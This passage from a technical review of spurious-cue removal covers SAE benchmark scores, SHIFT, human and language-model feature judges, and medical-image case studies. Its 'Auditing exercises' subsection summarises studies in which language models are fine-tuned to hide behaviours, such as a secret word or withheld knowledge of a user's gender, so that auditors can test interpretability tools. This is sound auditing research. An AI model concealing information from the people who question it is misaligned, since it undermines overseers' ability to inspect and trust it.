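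SCR scores track autoencoder quality fairly well when ten features are ablated, but tend to fall as quality rises when 500 are. Even with ten, a perfect autoencoder, built from the true directions, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones, probably because SCR ablates a fixed number of features. A perfect autoencoder might need only one ablation to remove the cue, and the other nine would then remove features unrelated to it. If an autoencoder spread the cue over ten features, all ten ablations could help remove it. In SHIFT, a person ablates only the features that seem irrelevant to the task, so it doesn't necessarily share this problem.

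Chanin also varied how often and how strongly the artificial features were active. The correlation for SCR with ten features then ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, which he considers too large a difference to be sampling noise. But each correlation comes from only five autoencoders, and the rank correlation between unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. This result is therefore weaker evidence than the others.

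For the third check, he followed scores during training. A useful score should improve as the autoencoder learns, and it should differ between designs by more than it fluctuates. He trained two Matryoshka autoencoders and two of a simpler type, BatchTopK, on 1.5 billion tokens of text. With 50 or more ablated features, both SCR and TPP fell during training for all four. For the two BatchTopK autoencoders, SCR also fell with fewer ablated features, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens with ten, and by 0.065 and 0.070 with 20, SAEBench's preferred setting.

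Chanin's trends leave out the untrained state and the first 100 million tokens, so they don't establish his claim that the decline implies an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. The 2024 study found that SCR gained 85% of its final value in the first 20 million tokens, so the score may rise quickly and then drift down. Conceivably, long training really does make features harder to remove by splitting them further. But the artificial data offer a simpler explanation for the settings with many ablated features, since SCR was negatively correlated with true quality in those settings.

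Chanin then compared four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested subsets they used at each training step, with three random seeds each. The choice of variant explained 9% of the variance in SCR with ten features and 10% in TPP, compared with 39% for reconstruction error. On each score, the best variant was different for each seed, which he notes would happen 38% of the time by chance. SCR was better at separating designs that differed a lot.

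He concludes that researchers should avoid both scores. The case against TPP is strong, and so is the case against using SCR with many ablated features or to compare similar autoencoders. SCR still seems somewhat informative when differences are large and only ten or twenty features are ablated. For instance, the Matryoshka advantage also appears on the artificial data, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could directly measure the recovery of the true features.

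One of the audit's controls even supports using the rejected scores. Chanin shuffled an autoencoder's directions, so that each feature's strength was paired with another feature's direction. SCR with ten features fell from 0.208 to −0.002, but the probing score he rates most reliable stayed at 0.881 because it uses only the strengths. An ablation subtracts a direction from the activations, so a score that ignores directions can't show whether the edit will work. RAVEL's disentanglement score, which he also recommends, did detect the shuffling. RAVEL tests whether changing some features can, for example, make a language model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

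Both scores remain in use. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) applies them with 2 to 100 ablated features. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) use SCR as evidence for a method that ties the direction that detects a feature to the direction that represents it. On Gemma, standard training scored slightly higher with up to 110 features active at a time, and their method scored higher with more. An autoencoder with more active features is less selective, so this result conflicts with their suggestion that the benefit grows with selectivity. By the audit's standard, a slight lead for either method would also need several runs to confirm.

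### Comparisons with simple probes

SAEBench shows that SAE features line up with human concepts better than individual activation coordinates do. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues report about 65% accuracy for probes that read a single coordinate. In Chanin's runs on the same layer, probes that read a single SAE feature reached 72–76%, and probes that read five reached 85–87%. The large gain from using five features suggests that the autoencoder rarely captures a whole concept in a single feature, which makes concepts harder to ablate.

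A single coordinate is a weak baseline, however, and the usual alternative is logistic regression on all the activations. According to Chanin's summary, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that probes on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression when data were scarce, when labels were noisy, and when the inputs changed between training and use. The last condition is the closest to a spurious cue, so if SAE features made probes less likely to pick up such cues, the benefit should have appeared there.

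Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a safety-relevant probing task in 2025, and announced in the title of its report that it was deprioritizing SAE research. Chanin also cites a comparison by Wu and colleagues in which steering a language model with SAE features worked less well than prompting it or adding a difference of average activations. These findings came from researchers in the field, such as Neel Nanda, who co-wrote SAEBench, the probing study and the DeepMind report.

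In these comparisons, logistic regression is trained with labels for the concept of interest, which SHIFT's user lacks. On fully ambiguous data, it would learn the cue. The negative results therefore count against using an autoencoder when disambiguating labels exist, as in the quick version of SCR, but they don't rule out a role for SAE features when nobody has such labels. Anyone who can train a separate gender probe could also erase gender with LEACE or project out the probe's direction, so a benchmark of SAE edits should report how well those methods work.

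Studies disagree on whether trained autoencoders outperform random baselines. Chanin cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched trained autoencoders on probing and causal edits. In his own control, an autoencoder with random weights and the usual number of active features scored about zero on SCR and 0.745 on probing, compared with 0.881 on probing for the trained one. The two studies may have built their random baselines differently. At least in Chanin's version, training clearly improves removal, but an untrained autoencoder achieves much of the probing accuracy.

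Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that probes on SAE features also do poorly on artificial activations in which every concept is a single direction by construction. Language models may not store concepts as single directions, but this result suggests that such a mismatch isn't the only reason the probes do poorly. None of the SAE designs they tested recovered the features perfectly. One of them, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed the activations well by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the true features, so reconstruction alone is a poor basis for choosing a design.

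In Chanin's set of 35, the average cosine between a learned direction and its true counterpart ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Suppose the cue's feature has a cosine of 0.79 and its strength equals the activation's component along the learned direction. Ablating it then removes $0.79^2$, or about 62%, of the cue and leaves 38%. In the earlier Gaussian example, that would reduce the weight on the cue from 2 to about 0.75 and raise accuracy where cue and label disagree from 9% to only 34%. Other features may represent the rest of the cue, but someone would have to recognise and ablate those too.

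## Studies of whether people and language models can pick out the spurious features

SHIFT worked on the biographies because the researchers correctly judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant, but they already knew gender was the cue. Several studies have measured how well people and language models judge features or explanations, but hardly any combine SAE features with a cue the judge doesn't know about.

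### Known and unknown cues

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three older kinds of explanation. Feature attribution highlights the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Concept activation, in a version called TCAV, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept direction the user supplies. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

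The researchers planted one of three cues (a hospital's text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training images of a single class. The tasks were to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network assigned to other classes and measured how often its answer switched to the cue's class. They called a network faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

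They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of two randomly assigned groups knew about the possible cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound classifier, cues unknown | Sound classifier, cues known | Faulty classifier, cues unknown | Faulty classifier, cues known |
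|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who used TCAV and knew about the cues rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the cue is unknown. The medians are slightly more favourable to the methods, since people who didn't know about the cues rated the faulty classifier 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough to make people reject the classifier. One-point differences need caution, though, because people who knew about the cues but saw no explanation rated the faulty classifier a point higher than the sound one.

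The explanations were unreliable in two ways. Adebayo and colleagues compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the cue, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. Maps from faulty networks scored 0.47 to 0.88 when the cue was the tag but only 0.13 to 0.35 when it was the blur, so the methods largely missed the blur, which was less visible. Maps from sound networks, which did not rely on the tag, still scored 0.41 to 0.81 on images that contained it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a classifier uses the tag.

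Uninformative explanations can also make people worse at predicting a classifier's answers than no explanation at all. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports this result from experiments with 1,150 online participants. One experiment used a classifier with a bias in telling huskies from wolves. Participants saw five examples of its answers and then predicted its answers on seven new images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some of the older methods may detect unknown cues. However, its score evaluates the explanation methods, and even good explanations may not help the people who read them.

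TCAV's main limitation is that the user has to think of the cue first. For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues had a radiologist mark anatomical concepts such as the wrist and the finger joints. When they left the tag out of the tested concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish the concept scores of faulty networks from those of sound ones. They also tried ACE, an earlier method that finds candidate concepts by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they examined and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

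A ranked list of SAE features doesn't have this limitation, because a feature for the cue can appear on it even if nobody suspected the cue. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports an example that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues came across while studying probes that distinguish human writing from text generated by ChatGPT. One SAE feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then found that the generated texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

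Reading the features worked in this case, since the researchers found a cue they hadn't known about and confirmed it in the data. But they could have found it without an autoencoder. When they ran an ordinary logistic-regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it was also most active on punctuation.

### People marking concepts for deletion

In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' study, thirty volunteers crossed out suspicious concepts in a list, which recovered about 80% of the gain from greedy deletion. A smaller study suggests that this result depends heavily on the classifier. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six computer-science graduate students to mark spurious concepts in two kinds of concept bottleneck, PIP-Net and Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc bottleneck. PIP-Net represents each concept by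 image patches, and the students saw the ten patches that activated it most. The post-hoc bottleneck's concepts are words or phrases such as "harbor" or "hooked seabird beak".

The students knew the task but had no accuracy figures or group labels. Their instructions explained spurious cues with the example of wolves photographed in snow. For PIP-Net, students were instructed to mark any concept that did not focus on the object to be classified, which reveals much of the answer when the cue is the background. For the word-based model, they were told that the researchers had added some potentially spurious concepts.

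On patches, pairs of students had agreement scores of 97.9% for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift. On words, their scores were only 51.4% and 44.8%. Enouen and Galhotra don't define the score. If it is the share of concepts that both students classified the same way, 44.8% is below the 50% expected from tossing coins. If it counts only the overlap between the concepts they marked, the result is less alarming. Either way, two people with the same instructions could produce quite different edits to the word-based model.

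In a separate run, the researchers gave the word lists to OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5. In the prompt, they defined a concept as spurious if it was not a physical attribute of the object and might correlate with the label because of bias in the dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy after each edit.

| Judge and type of concept | Dataset | Unedited | Marked concepts deleted | Deleted, then retrained | CBDebug |
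|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, patches | Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Students, patches | MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Students, words | Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Students, words | MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |
| GPT-3.5, words | Waterbirds | 25.8% | 2.5% | 38.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-3.5, words | MetaShift | 84.5% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 87.5% |
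| GPT-3.5, words | CelebA | 8.7% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 51.3% |

Deleting the marked words lowered worst-group accuracy in every case. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the word-based classifiers had too few concepts to lose any, with only about 10 to 30 compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net. Even when a judge correctly recognises "beach" and "forest" as backgrounds, deleting them can leave a classifier that barely works. On Waterbirds, the results after deletion also varied widely between students, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points.

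Retraining on the original data repaired some of the damage, but part of the cue came back. In one word-based Waterbirds classifier, an edit like the students' removed background concepts such as "beach", "harbor" and "forest". After retraining, "water" and "bamboo" appeared among the most important concepts. The judges had seen only the concepts the classifier was already using, so they could not reject the replacements. In the biographies experiment, the refit after SHIFT did not make the classifier use gender again, but a classifier with more ways to represent its cue might start using it again after retraining.

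CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's own method, makes better use of the same judgements. It treats the scores of the marked concepts as estimated cue labels, then reweights the training images so that these scores no longer predict the class. It also mixes pictures of marked concepts into images where the cue and label probably agree. Reweighting relies on the few training images where the cue and label disagree, such as the 240 in Waterbirds. Fully ambiguous data, where the two always agree, would have no such images, so only the mixing could help.

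GPT-3.5 marked more concepts than the students did, and on Waterbirds its choices led to slightly higher accuracy after CBDebug. With standard deviations of 6 and 16 points, that difference doesn't show that GPT-3.5 chose better. The comparison still suggests that a language model can replace a person when the prompt describes the kind of cue to look for.

### Language models judging SAE features

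Karvonen and colleagues wanted a language model to take over the person's role in SHIFT. Their judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, saw the following information about each feature:

- the five passages on which the feature was most active, from a sample of 10,000 random web texts, with the activating words marked
- the five words that the feature made the language model most likely to produce
- four worked examples of how to score a feature

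The judge summarised the passages and the words in one sentence each, briefly discussed its decision, and then gave each concept on a list a score from 0 to 4 for how closely the feature related to it. A score of 4 meant that most of the evidence clearly related to the concept, and a score of 1 meant that only single words were distantly related to it. For the biographies, the list included "gender" alongside the professions, so the test does not show whether the judge would have noticed a cue that was not listed.

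To check the scores, Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, which met the researchers' minimum of 0.4. If the judge and the researchers each considered half of the features related to a concept, these values would correspond to raw agreement of 72% and 79%.

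Those figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers adjusted the prompt after looking at the cases where the ratings differed. They don't report new labels for the final prompt. With 60 examples, the margin of error on kappa is roughly ±0.2, which is too wide to conclude that the judge was better at recognising profession than gender.

The judge's typical error was to miss a connection and give a related feature a score of 0, so Karvonen and colleagues counted any score of 1 or more as related. The harm from a missed connection depends on which features the edit ablates. If it ablates every feature related to the cue, a missed gender feature leaves some of the cue in place. If it ablates every feature unrelated to the task, as in SHIFT, a missed nursing feature is ablated too, which removes part of the intended feature.

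The correlation of 0.81 between autoencoders' scores with and without the judge's filter doesn't show whether the judge was right, because a judge that approved every feature would leave the scores unchanged and give a correlation of exactly 1.

More recent results suggest that written descriptions of features are often inaccurate. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a language model named the SAE features used to predict whether clinical trials would be completed. A second model had to identify the passages where each feature was active from its name alone. The test required a correlation of at least 0.7 between the second model's answers and the feature's actual activity.

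| Names that passed | SAE features | Neurons | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 46% | 25% | 20% |
| Harder test | 25% | 7% | 4% |

The autoencoder makes features easier to name, but more than half of its names failed even the standard test. SHIFT requires less. A judge may recognize that a feature relates to gender without predicting exactly when it is active, and Karvonen and colleagues say that their judge has a lower bar. Still, a name that describes only some of a feature's activity could miss a second role that the feature plays in the task. *SAE-Audit* deals with unreliable names by building its explanations only from features whose names passed the test.

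The features a language model picks also depend on how the question is worded. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) prompts a language model to select features for inferring a user's gender. The prompt lists pronouns, names and gendered terms, and limits the choice to strong, explicit indicators. This would suit the biographies, where features for "she" and "husband" mattered most, but it would probably miss the features for formal phrasing and academic language that Shan and Mueller found behind some stereotypes.

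### Auditing exercises

Another way to test this judgement is to see whether an auditor can find a behaviour hidden in a language model. Researchers usually fine-tune the model to have the concealed behaviour, then measure how much a tool helps an auditing agent uncover it, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains. This gives them a known right answer, which they lack with ordinary models. But the paper warns that the results can vary greatly with how the researchers trained the model, and that a tool's advantage may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. A cue that a classifier picks up from skewed data is closer to a naturally arising behaviour than to a planted one.

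Auditing exercises often specify what sort of secret to look for. In one from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the target model has learned a secret word, and a smaller auditor model has to guess it from descriptions of SAE features. In another, the target has information about the user's gender but doesn't reveal it when asked. Both are useful tests of whether feature descriptions contain the answer, but they resemble Adebayo and colleagues' condition with known cues.

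*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) distinguishes the information in the descriptions from the judge's ability to use it. The researchers trained one model on data with toxic comments and another on data without them. Qwen3-14B, a language model standing in for a human judge, then used SAE explanations to decide whether a given model had been trained on toxic comments. The information available to an ideal judge rose as the explanation grew from one feature to three, then levelled off close to that of the full explanation, but Qwen3-14B did not use all of it. If human judges have the same weakness, showing them more features won't help much, but training them to read the descriptions might.

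*Pando* (2026) tests the related skill of predicting a language model's answers to new inputs. The model is fine-tuned to answer yes or no according to a planted decision tree over ten named fields, like those on a form. Before making its predictions, an auditing agent sees the model's answers to ten random inputs and, in some conditions, an interpretability tool's output for those inputs. Because the researchers planted the rule, they can check whether a tool points to the fields that matter.

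An auditor who can predict a classifier's answers must still judge which of its features are legitimate. To recognise that gender is a spurious feature, for example, the auditor has to know that the task was to recognise professions. That step is trivial for the biographies but may be the hard part in other tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes even the earlier step of working out what a classifier uses as unsolved. It calls making tools that look inside a model give auditing agents an exceptional advantage an open challenge.

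### Descriptions that draw on broad text

Karvonen and colleagues' judge read passages from general text, in which gender and profession don't always occur together. The same was true of The Pile in the original biographies experiment. Critics of SHIFT can therefore object that the feature descriptions reintroduce data that separate the two. For example, if a feature is active in biographies of female nurses, it might represent women or nurses, and those biographies alone can't show which. If the judge also sees the feature respond to a passage about a female lawyer, it can conclude that the feature represents women, but the ambiguous dataset could not have contained that passage.

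Marks replies that the ambiguous biographies would have been enough in this case. Some features respond only to female pronouns, and a reader could see this from the nurses' biographies, because these features activate on "she" and not on "hospital". The reader couldn't strictly rule out a feature that responds to "she" only when it refers to a nurse, but Marks considers that far-fetched. He admits that larger models and subtler behaviours might make such hypotheses harder to dismiss.

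The reply is convincing for the biographies, though Marks states it as a confident expectation, not an experimental result. Gender and profession always go together within each biography, but they appear in different words. An SAE feature has a separate strength for each word, so the features are easier to tell apart than the labels. The reply would be weaker if one of the two properties belonged to a whole text or image, like a formal tone or the blur in Adebayo and colleagues' images, because there might be no word or spot that reflects only one of them.

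It also covers only the step of interpreting the features. The researchers trained the autoencoders on broad text too, and an autoencoder trained only on ambiguous data might have merged gender and profession into a single feature, as the two-feature example showed. So broad text probably matters even if the judge never sees it. In practice, the method requires general text or images in which the two properties occur separately. Such data is much easier to find for gender and profession than for an artefact that appears only in one hospital's scans.

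### Features that look alike

A more serious objection is that a judge can't tell apart some pairs of features, such as Marks's example of "true" and "true according to smart humans". For either feature, a judge reading the passages where it is active would see a list of true statements.

If two features are equally active on every passage the judge sees and promote the same words, their descriptions will be identical. More passages help only if the features respond differently to some of them and the judge can tell which response is correct. A true statement that smart humans reject would separate the two features, but the judge would probably reject it too.

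Marks grants the objection. He expects the method to fail completely at this step, even if the autoencoder captured everything that mattered in the classifier. He proposes two lines of research. One is to interpret features by finding out which other features activate them and what the network uses them for. Marks would treat it as a warning sign if a feature for how intelligent the questioner is helped determine *whether* a classifier calls a statement true, and not just how it phrases an answer.

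The other is to look for problems in which the bad feature is conspicuous. In the guarded diamond example, Marks expects that the bad classifier's answer would always depend on representing the camera, whereas a good one wouldn't need to. The judge would only have to recognise a feature about cameras, which is far easier than distinguishing truth from the beliefs of smart people. Marks suggests testing this on a benchmark from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which measurements of an outcome can be tampered with.

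Adebayo and colleagues' results lend the proposal some support, since TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but struggled with the blur even when the researchers tested for it directly. The results also point to a limit of the proposal. A camera is conspicuous because the designers know that the system's score depends on it, so it is closer to a known cue than to an unknown one. If a classifier exploited some other weakness in the measurement, the judge would have to recognise a feature that nobody had suspected.

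## Case studies on medical images and ImageNet

Unlike the cue in Waterbirds, which researchers added on purpose, cues in medical images arise from ordinary hospital routine, and people may not notice them until a network has learned to use them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on X-rays from a third institution, in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled "pneumonia", compared with about 1% at the other two. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Its labelling software was also more liberal, counting a case as positive if the radiologist merely mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

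The hospital is therefore a strong predictor of the label. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified it for more than 99.9% of these images. Part of the signal came from metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left and right. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so masking the tokens would have left most of the cue in place.

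Images from within Mount Sinai contained a similar cue. The inpatient wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. A network could identify the department perfectly from the images, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand.

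To test whether networks use such differences, they drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They varied only the pneumonia rate at each hospital, keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
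| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicts the disease, the better the network scores on new images from the same hospitals, but its score on images from Indiana tends to fall. The size of that fall is uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana images were labeled "pneumonia". The 95% intervals for the highest and lowest Indiana scores overlap (0.645–0.819 and 0.552–0.730).

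Testing on each hospital's images separately can also reveal this cue, without a third hospital. A network trained on all the data from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. The cue is constant within one hospital, so it can't help the network there. This comparison requires somebody to suspect that the network is using the hospital as a cue, and each hospital must have both sick and healthy patients.

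### Refitting the last layer on skin images

Zech and colleagues measured the problem but did not try to edit the networks. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried deep feature reweighting on 20,394 skin images from the public ISIC archive. The classifier has to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Coloured patches appear on the skin in 8,349 of the 17,881 benign images and in none of the 2,513 malignant ones.

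The researchers knew about the patches from earlier work. Because no image showed a malignant lesion with a patch, they created that group by pasting patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They refitted the last layer on a validation set with 60 images per group and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. For comparison, they also used the Waterbirds dataset, where accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 72.9% to 92.6%, much as in the original work.

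| Group | Unedited | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a gain of 21 points for the worst group, which they define as the group with the lowest accuracy before the refit. After the refit, benign lesions without a patch have the lowest accuracy, so the minimum accuracy across groups rises by only 13 points.

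It isn't clear how much of this gain has to do with patches. Before the refit, the network recognised malignant lesions about equally often with and without a pasted patch. If it had treated the pasted patches as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have done worse with them. The training set contained 7.5 times as many benign images as malignant ones, so a refit on balanced data makes "malignant" a more likely answer for every image, just as class balancing made "blond" more likely on CelebA. That would explain both the gain on malignant lesions and the loss on benign ones. Alternatively, the network may have relied on real patches but failed to recognise the pasted ones.

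After the refit, pasting a patch onto a malignant lesion now makes the network more likely to answer "malignant", yet it still does better on benign lesions with real patches than on those without. The refitted layer may have learned to tell real patches from pasted ones. In the refitting data, every patch on a malignant lesion was pasted and every patch on a benign lesion was real, so traces of the pasting would predict the label perfectly. The test images contained the same kind of pasted patches, so relying on those traces would have helped on the test too. If this explanation is right, the 98.6% is weak evidence of how the network would classify a malignant lesion with a real patch.

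Le and colleagues also used activation maps, a form of feature attribution, to check whether the model still relied on the patches after the refit. In some images of benign lesions with patches, the refit moved the emphasis from the patch to the lesion, but in others part of the patch remained highlighted. They found three types of individual activations. Some respond only to patches or other irrelevant areas, some respond only to the lesion, and a mixed type responds to the lesion unless a patch is present, in which case it responds to the patch. The refit set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero on average but kept some activations of the mixed type. A linear layer can only raise or lower the weight of such an activation, which affects both of its roles. The researchers caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not carry over to other datasets.

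### Suppressing an artifact's direction

Another group of methods edits the activations and can help find the cue as well. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), by Anders and colleagues, introduced class artifact compensation (ClArC). "Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals. The suppressing version works as follows:

1. For each image of a class, calculate a feature-attribution heat map.
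2. Cluster the heat maps, so that images on which the network seems to use similar evidence end up together.
3. Have a person inspect the clusters and mark any that show an artifact, such as a watermark.
4. Within one class, compare the activations of images with and without the artifact to find its direction $v$.
5. Replace each image's component along $v$ with the average component of the artifact-free images:

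$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v + (v\cdot \bar h_{\text{clean}})\,v$$

Comparing images within one class keeps the label from biasing the estimated artifact direction, as it does in He and colleagues' within-class erasure. Here one class is enough, as long as some of its images contain the artifact and others don't. The method can handle patches that appear only beside benign lesions, where last-layer retraining would have an empty group. It doesn't work if every benign image contains the artifact and no malignant image does.

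A second version, augmentive ClArC, moves all the activations towards the artifact while retraining the later layers. Every image then seems to contain the artifact, so the artifact no longer helps predict the class.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, built a repeatable procedure around these edits. As a second way to find cues, they displayed the parts of images that individual channels of the network respond to. In a set of 25,331 skin images, they found that networks used band-aids, rulers and ink marks on the skin. In hand X-rays used to estimate children's bone age, they found an "L" that radiologists add to mark the left side. Because the images are scaled to make all hands a similar size, the "L" is larger for younger children and so indicates their age. This cue appeared in the channel displays but not in the heat-map clusters.

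To test the edits without a balanced set, the researchers used the artifact's direction to locate band-aids in the images, cut them out, and pasted them into test images. They also planted an artifact, the words "Clever Hans", in 10% of the melanoma training images, and later added the words to every test image. The table compares the two ClArC versions with an older method that retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the artifact's pixels. The unedited networks received the same amount of extra training without a correction.

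| Network and edit | Accuracy, band-aid pasted | Accuracy, words pasted | Share of heat map on the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, unedited | 71.5% | 19.1% | 76.3% |
| Direction suppressed | 73.0% | 19.1% | 76.1% |
| Direction added | 73.1% | 21.0% | 75.5% |
| Pixels penalised | 74.4% | 32.4% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-18, unedited | 76.8% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| Direction suppressed | 75.9% | 34.4% | 33.6% |
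| Direction added | 76.2% | 45.3% | 38.4% |
| Pixels penalised | 77.1% | 75.7% | 16.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, unedited | 80.1% | 30.2% | 63.9% |
| Direction suppressed | 80.4% | 29.8% | 62.5% |
| Direction added | 80.1% | 79.4% | 65.6% |
| Pixels penalised | 80.1% | 65.9% | 24.6% |

For the band-aids, which nobody had planted, no edit gained more than three points. The unedited networks scored only five to nine points higher on the original images than on those with a pasted band-aid, so there was little to gain, and part of that gap may arise because the band-aid covers the lesion. The planted words lowered accuracy far more, but suppressing their direction did not improve it in any of the three networks. Pahde and colleagues write that all the methods generally improved the networks, except for the words in VGG-16, but this is too favourable to the suppressing version. They chose the layer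 to edit and the strength of the penalty by performance on validation data.

They penalised three natural cues in VGG-16 one after another, keeping the earlier penalties in place so that the network would not relearn the old cues. Accuracy on images with a pasted ruler rose from 68.7% to 71.8%, with a pasted band-aid from 71.5% to 74.5%, and with a pasted skin mark from 71.8% to 72.4%. Accuracy on the original images barely changed.

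*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) later improved the search for affected images. The researchers fit a direction to a few known examples, ranked all other images by $v \cdot h$, had a person check the top of the list, and fit the direction again. They found rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed. They also tested a "reactive" edit, which suppresses the direction only in images that seem to contain the artifact, to avoid harming predictions on the rest. A ResNet-50 edited this way scored 97% on clean images of the digestive tract and 92% on images with an added timestamp. For skin images, the scores were 87% on clean images and 60% on images with an added black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, so a lot of the cue's influence remained. The researchers had planted both artifacts.

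They also point out that searching for unusual clusters or channels can miss a dominant cue, because it may not look unusual. The timestamp, for example, did not stand out clearly as an outlier. The search is thus least reliable when the cue appears in nearly every image of the class.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods under conditions closer to medical practice, with little data, a very strong spurious correlation, and a validation set as skewed as the training set. Choosing models and settings was unreliable because the validation set had so few examples from the rare groups. Clustering heat maps was a poor replacement for group labels when the features were complex or the rare groups very small. Explanation-based methods still generally did better than the others they tested,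 deep feature reweighting and Group DRO.

The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped to develop. An image generator changes each picture just enough to flip the classifier's answer, and an expert judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the new picture joins the training set with its old label. According to Delzer and Bender, earlier experiments showed that this can work even when cue and label always agree, since the generator supplies the missing combinations of cue and label. In this report's terms, the expert labels disambiguating examples made by the generator. Researchers can check the result by measuring how often the expert agrees with the classifier on the changed pictures. But they often use an unbiased model as the expert, and a hospital that had such a model would have little need to correct its own.

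### Removing components from ImageNet classifiers

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for unplanted cues in all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each class $k$, they multiplied the activations $\phi_j(x)$ by the class's last-layer weights $w_{kj}$ and computed the principal components of these products over the class's training images. This splits the class score $f_k(x)$ into one contribution per component:

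$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}$$

A contribution $\alpha_l$ is positive if the component raises the score above its average for the class, and negative if the component lowers the score below that average. For hummingbirds, the second component represents bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the training images. The method depends on that percentage being well below 100. If every hummingbird had been photographed at a feeder, the feeder would cause little variation within the class and would be hard to separate from the bird.

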